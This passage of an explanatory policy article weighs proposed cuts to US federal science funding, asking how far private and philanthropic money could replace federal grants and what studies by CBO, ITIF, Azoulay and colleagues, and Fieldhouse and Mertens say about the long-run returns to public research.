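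Charities are closer to a substitute. The Science Philanthropy Alliance's *Science Philanthropy Indicators Report 2026* (2026) estimates that philanthropy supported $27.0 billion of research at universities and nonprofit institutes in 2024, or 21 percent of the total. This is well above the 6 percent in the table, probably because the alliance also counts research that universities pay for out of past donations. Philanthropic support would have to grow by about 22 percent to cover the whole $5.9 billion. That is conceivable, but donors would have to agree to it every year, and many of them give to medicine.

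Gil's argument works best for technologies that are close to being sold. Prometheus, the Genesis project on nuclear reactors, has a $60 million federal award, along with more than $200 million from industry and $30 million of private capital, according to The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. That is almost $4 of private money for each federal dollar, from companies that hope to build and sell reactors.

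Bob Mumgaard, the head of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, was less confident than Gil, even though fusion attracts a lot of private investment. He said at the Semafor event that the United States had funded basic fusion science well but was far behind China in backing the first commercial plants. Mumgaard has an interest in saying this because his company would benefit from more support, but he was describing the stage where private capital should be easiest to find.

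### What happens when federal grants shrink

*The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025) summarizes a study by Babina and colleagues that comes close to testing Gil's claim about private money. Babina and colleagues studied 22 universities from 2001 to 2017, looking at researchers whose area of study suddenly lost federal funding. Private money flowed in, but the researchers published fewer papers, particularly highly cited ones, and their laboratories produced fewer high-tech startups. They filed more patents, though other inventors cited those patents less often.

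Gil is therefore partly right that private funders step in, but they seem to want results they can own. Genesis needs data and methods that many laboratories can share, and private funders have less reason to pay for those.

Across the whole economy, however, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that analyzes budgets for Congress, expects private research spending to fall when federal research spending does. CBO's *Preliminary Analysis of How Federal Investment in Nondefense Research and Development* (2025) estimates that each extra federal dollar leads the private sector to spend another 25 cents on research, because companies build on what public research finds. CBO expects a cut to have roughly the reverse effect. On that basis, cutting $5.9 billion would eventually reduce private research spending by about $1.5 billion. The two findings are compatible, since a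 laboratory that loses its grant may find a company to pay for some of its work while other companies, with fewer discoveries to build on, do less research.

### What past research money produced

Pierre Azoulay and three colleagues asked what would have happened to medicine if NIH had been 40 percent smaller, a reduction about the size of the cut the White House sought for FY2026. NIH reviewers score every proposal, so the team could identify the lowest-ranked 40 percent of funded grants from 1980 to 2007. They then searched for those grants in the patents of 557 small-molecule drugs, which patients usually take as pills, approved between 2000 and 2023. Clancy, one of the four, says in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* that he likes the study partly because a non-specialist can easily follow it.

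The number of drugs linked to grants that would have disappeared depends on what counts as a link. The patents of 14 drugs, or 2.5 percent, directly acknowledge support from such a grant. But 51 percent of the drugs have a patent that cites at least one paper funded by one, according to MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*. The 51 percent figure made the headlines, but a citation can mean very little, and the researchers warn that a drug might well have existed without the paper its patent cites. They also used a stricter test, counting only drugs for which at least a quarter of the citations were to papers from these grants, and found 65, or 12 percent.

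Even the low figures suggest that an agency would lose useful research by cutting its weakest projects. Expert reviewers had ranked these grants near the bottom of the funded list, and some still led to drugs. Low-ranked grants in physics and chemistry probably produce useful results too, although the study covers only medicine. It also cannot show how many new drugs the government could have had by spending the money differently.

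Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, try to measure how government R&D affects the whole economy. They went through every major change in research appropriations since the Second World War at the Defense Department, DOE, NASA, NIH, NSF and their predecessors. They kept the changes that were mostly unexpected and had little to do with the state of the economy, because Congress might spend more on research when times are good. Then they followed business productivity for up to 15 years after each change.

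An increase in nondefense research raised productivity, but the effect became clear only after 8 to 15 years. An extra dollar of accumulated public research adds an estimated $1.40 to $2.10 to output each year, before allowing for knowledge going out of date. Comparable estimates for private research are around 55 cents. Defense research had no measurable effect within 15 years, perhaps because much of it is secret.

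These returns are remarkably high, but they are averages. Most of the extra money in the increases studied went to NASA, followed by NIH, so the estimate is a less certain guide to nuclear physics or ecology. The proposed cuts also differ from most of the funding changes in the data. In recent rounds of deficit reduction, Congress cut mainly defense research and spared or even increased funding for the rest. There is little experience of halving an agency like NSF, and the damage could be more than proportional to the cut if whole laboratories closed.

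### Estimates of the cost of cuts

Three groups have estimated how lower research spending would affect the economy. CBO analyzed an increase of $30 billion a year, about a third of nondefense research spending, for ten years. It expects a cut to have roughly the opposite effect, so the table reverses the sign of its estimates. ITIF, a technology policy think tank that supports federal research, published *How Reducing Federal R&D Reduces GDP Growth* (2025). *Preliminary Estimates of the Macroeconomic Costs of Cutting Federal Funding* (2025) is by González, Montecino and Ramaswamy of American University. The Science Coalition, a group of research universities, summarizes that paper's main figures in *What's at Stake* (2025).

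| Estimate | Cut | Effect on GDP |
|---|---|---|
| CBO | $30 billion a year for ten years | 0.1% lower in 2035, 0.8% lower in 2055 |
| ITIF | 20% of federal R&D | $717 billion to nearly $1.5 trillion lost over ten years |
| González and colleagues | 25% of public research | 3.8% lower after 25 to 30 years |
| González and colleagues | 50% of public research | 7.6% lower after 25 to 30 years |

ITIF's range is wide because the group compares the cut with several alternatives, including one in which the United States matches China's research spending as a share of GDP. Its ten-year totals equal roughly 0.2 to 0.5 percent of projected GDP over the same period.

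González and colleagues compare the loss from a 25 percent cut to the Great Recession. Their figure is almost five times CBO's for 2055, even though CBO assumed a larger percentage change in nondefense spending. One likely reason is that CBO's change lasts only ten years, so part of the effect has faded by 2055. The models also differ in assumptions that are hard to check against data, such as how quickly research loses its value. *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federal Investment in Research and Development* (Campbell, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard rate as 16 percent a year, while CBO uses 5 percent for the economy as a whole. Research loses half its value in four years at the standard rate and in more than 13 years at CBO's.

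CBO's estimate is the most cautious of the long-run figures. By that estimate, the White House's proposed $5.9 billion cut to the Office of Science and NSF would, if it lasted ten years, lower GDP by about 0.02 percent in 2035 and 0.16 percent in 2055. In an economy of today's size, 0.16 percent is nearly $50 billion a year, while the cut would save $59 billion in total over the decade. This calculation assumes that research in physics and ecology raises GDP as much as the average federal research project, but more than half of the spending in CBO's average goes to medicine.

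The savings from cutting research might not last. CBO found that borrowing to pay for more research would increase deficits in the first ten years but reduce them over thirty, because a larger economy produces more tax revenue. By the same reasoning, cutting research to reduce borrowing would lower deficits at first but raise them later.

None of these estimates accounts for AI, because they are based on data from decades when scientists hardly used it. They also concern effects that arrive much later than the ones Gil has in mind. A scientist with a good AI tool may publish more within a year, whereas CBO expects the effect of research spending on productivity to keep growing for 15 years. DOE wants to double research productivity by about 2035. By then, every laboratory could be using AI while the cuts had barely affected economic statistics, because most of the loss would come later.
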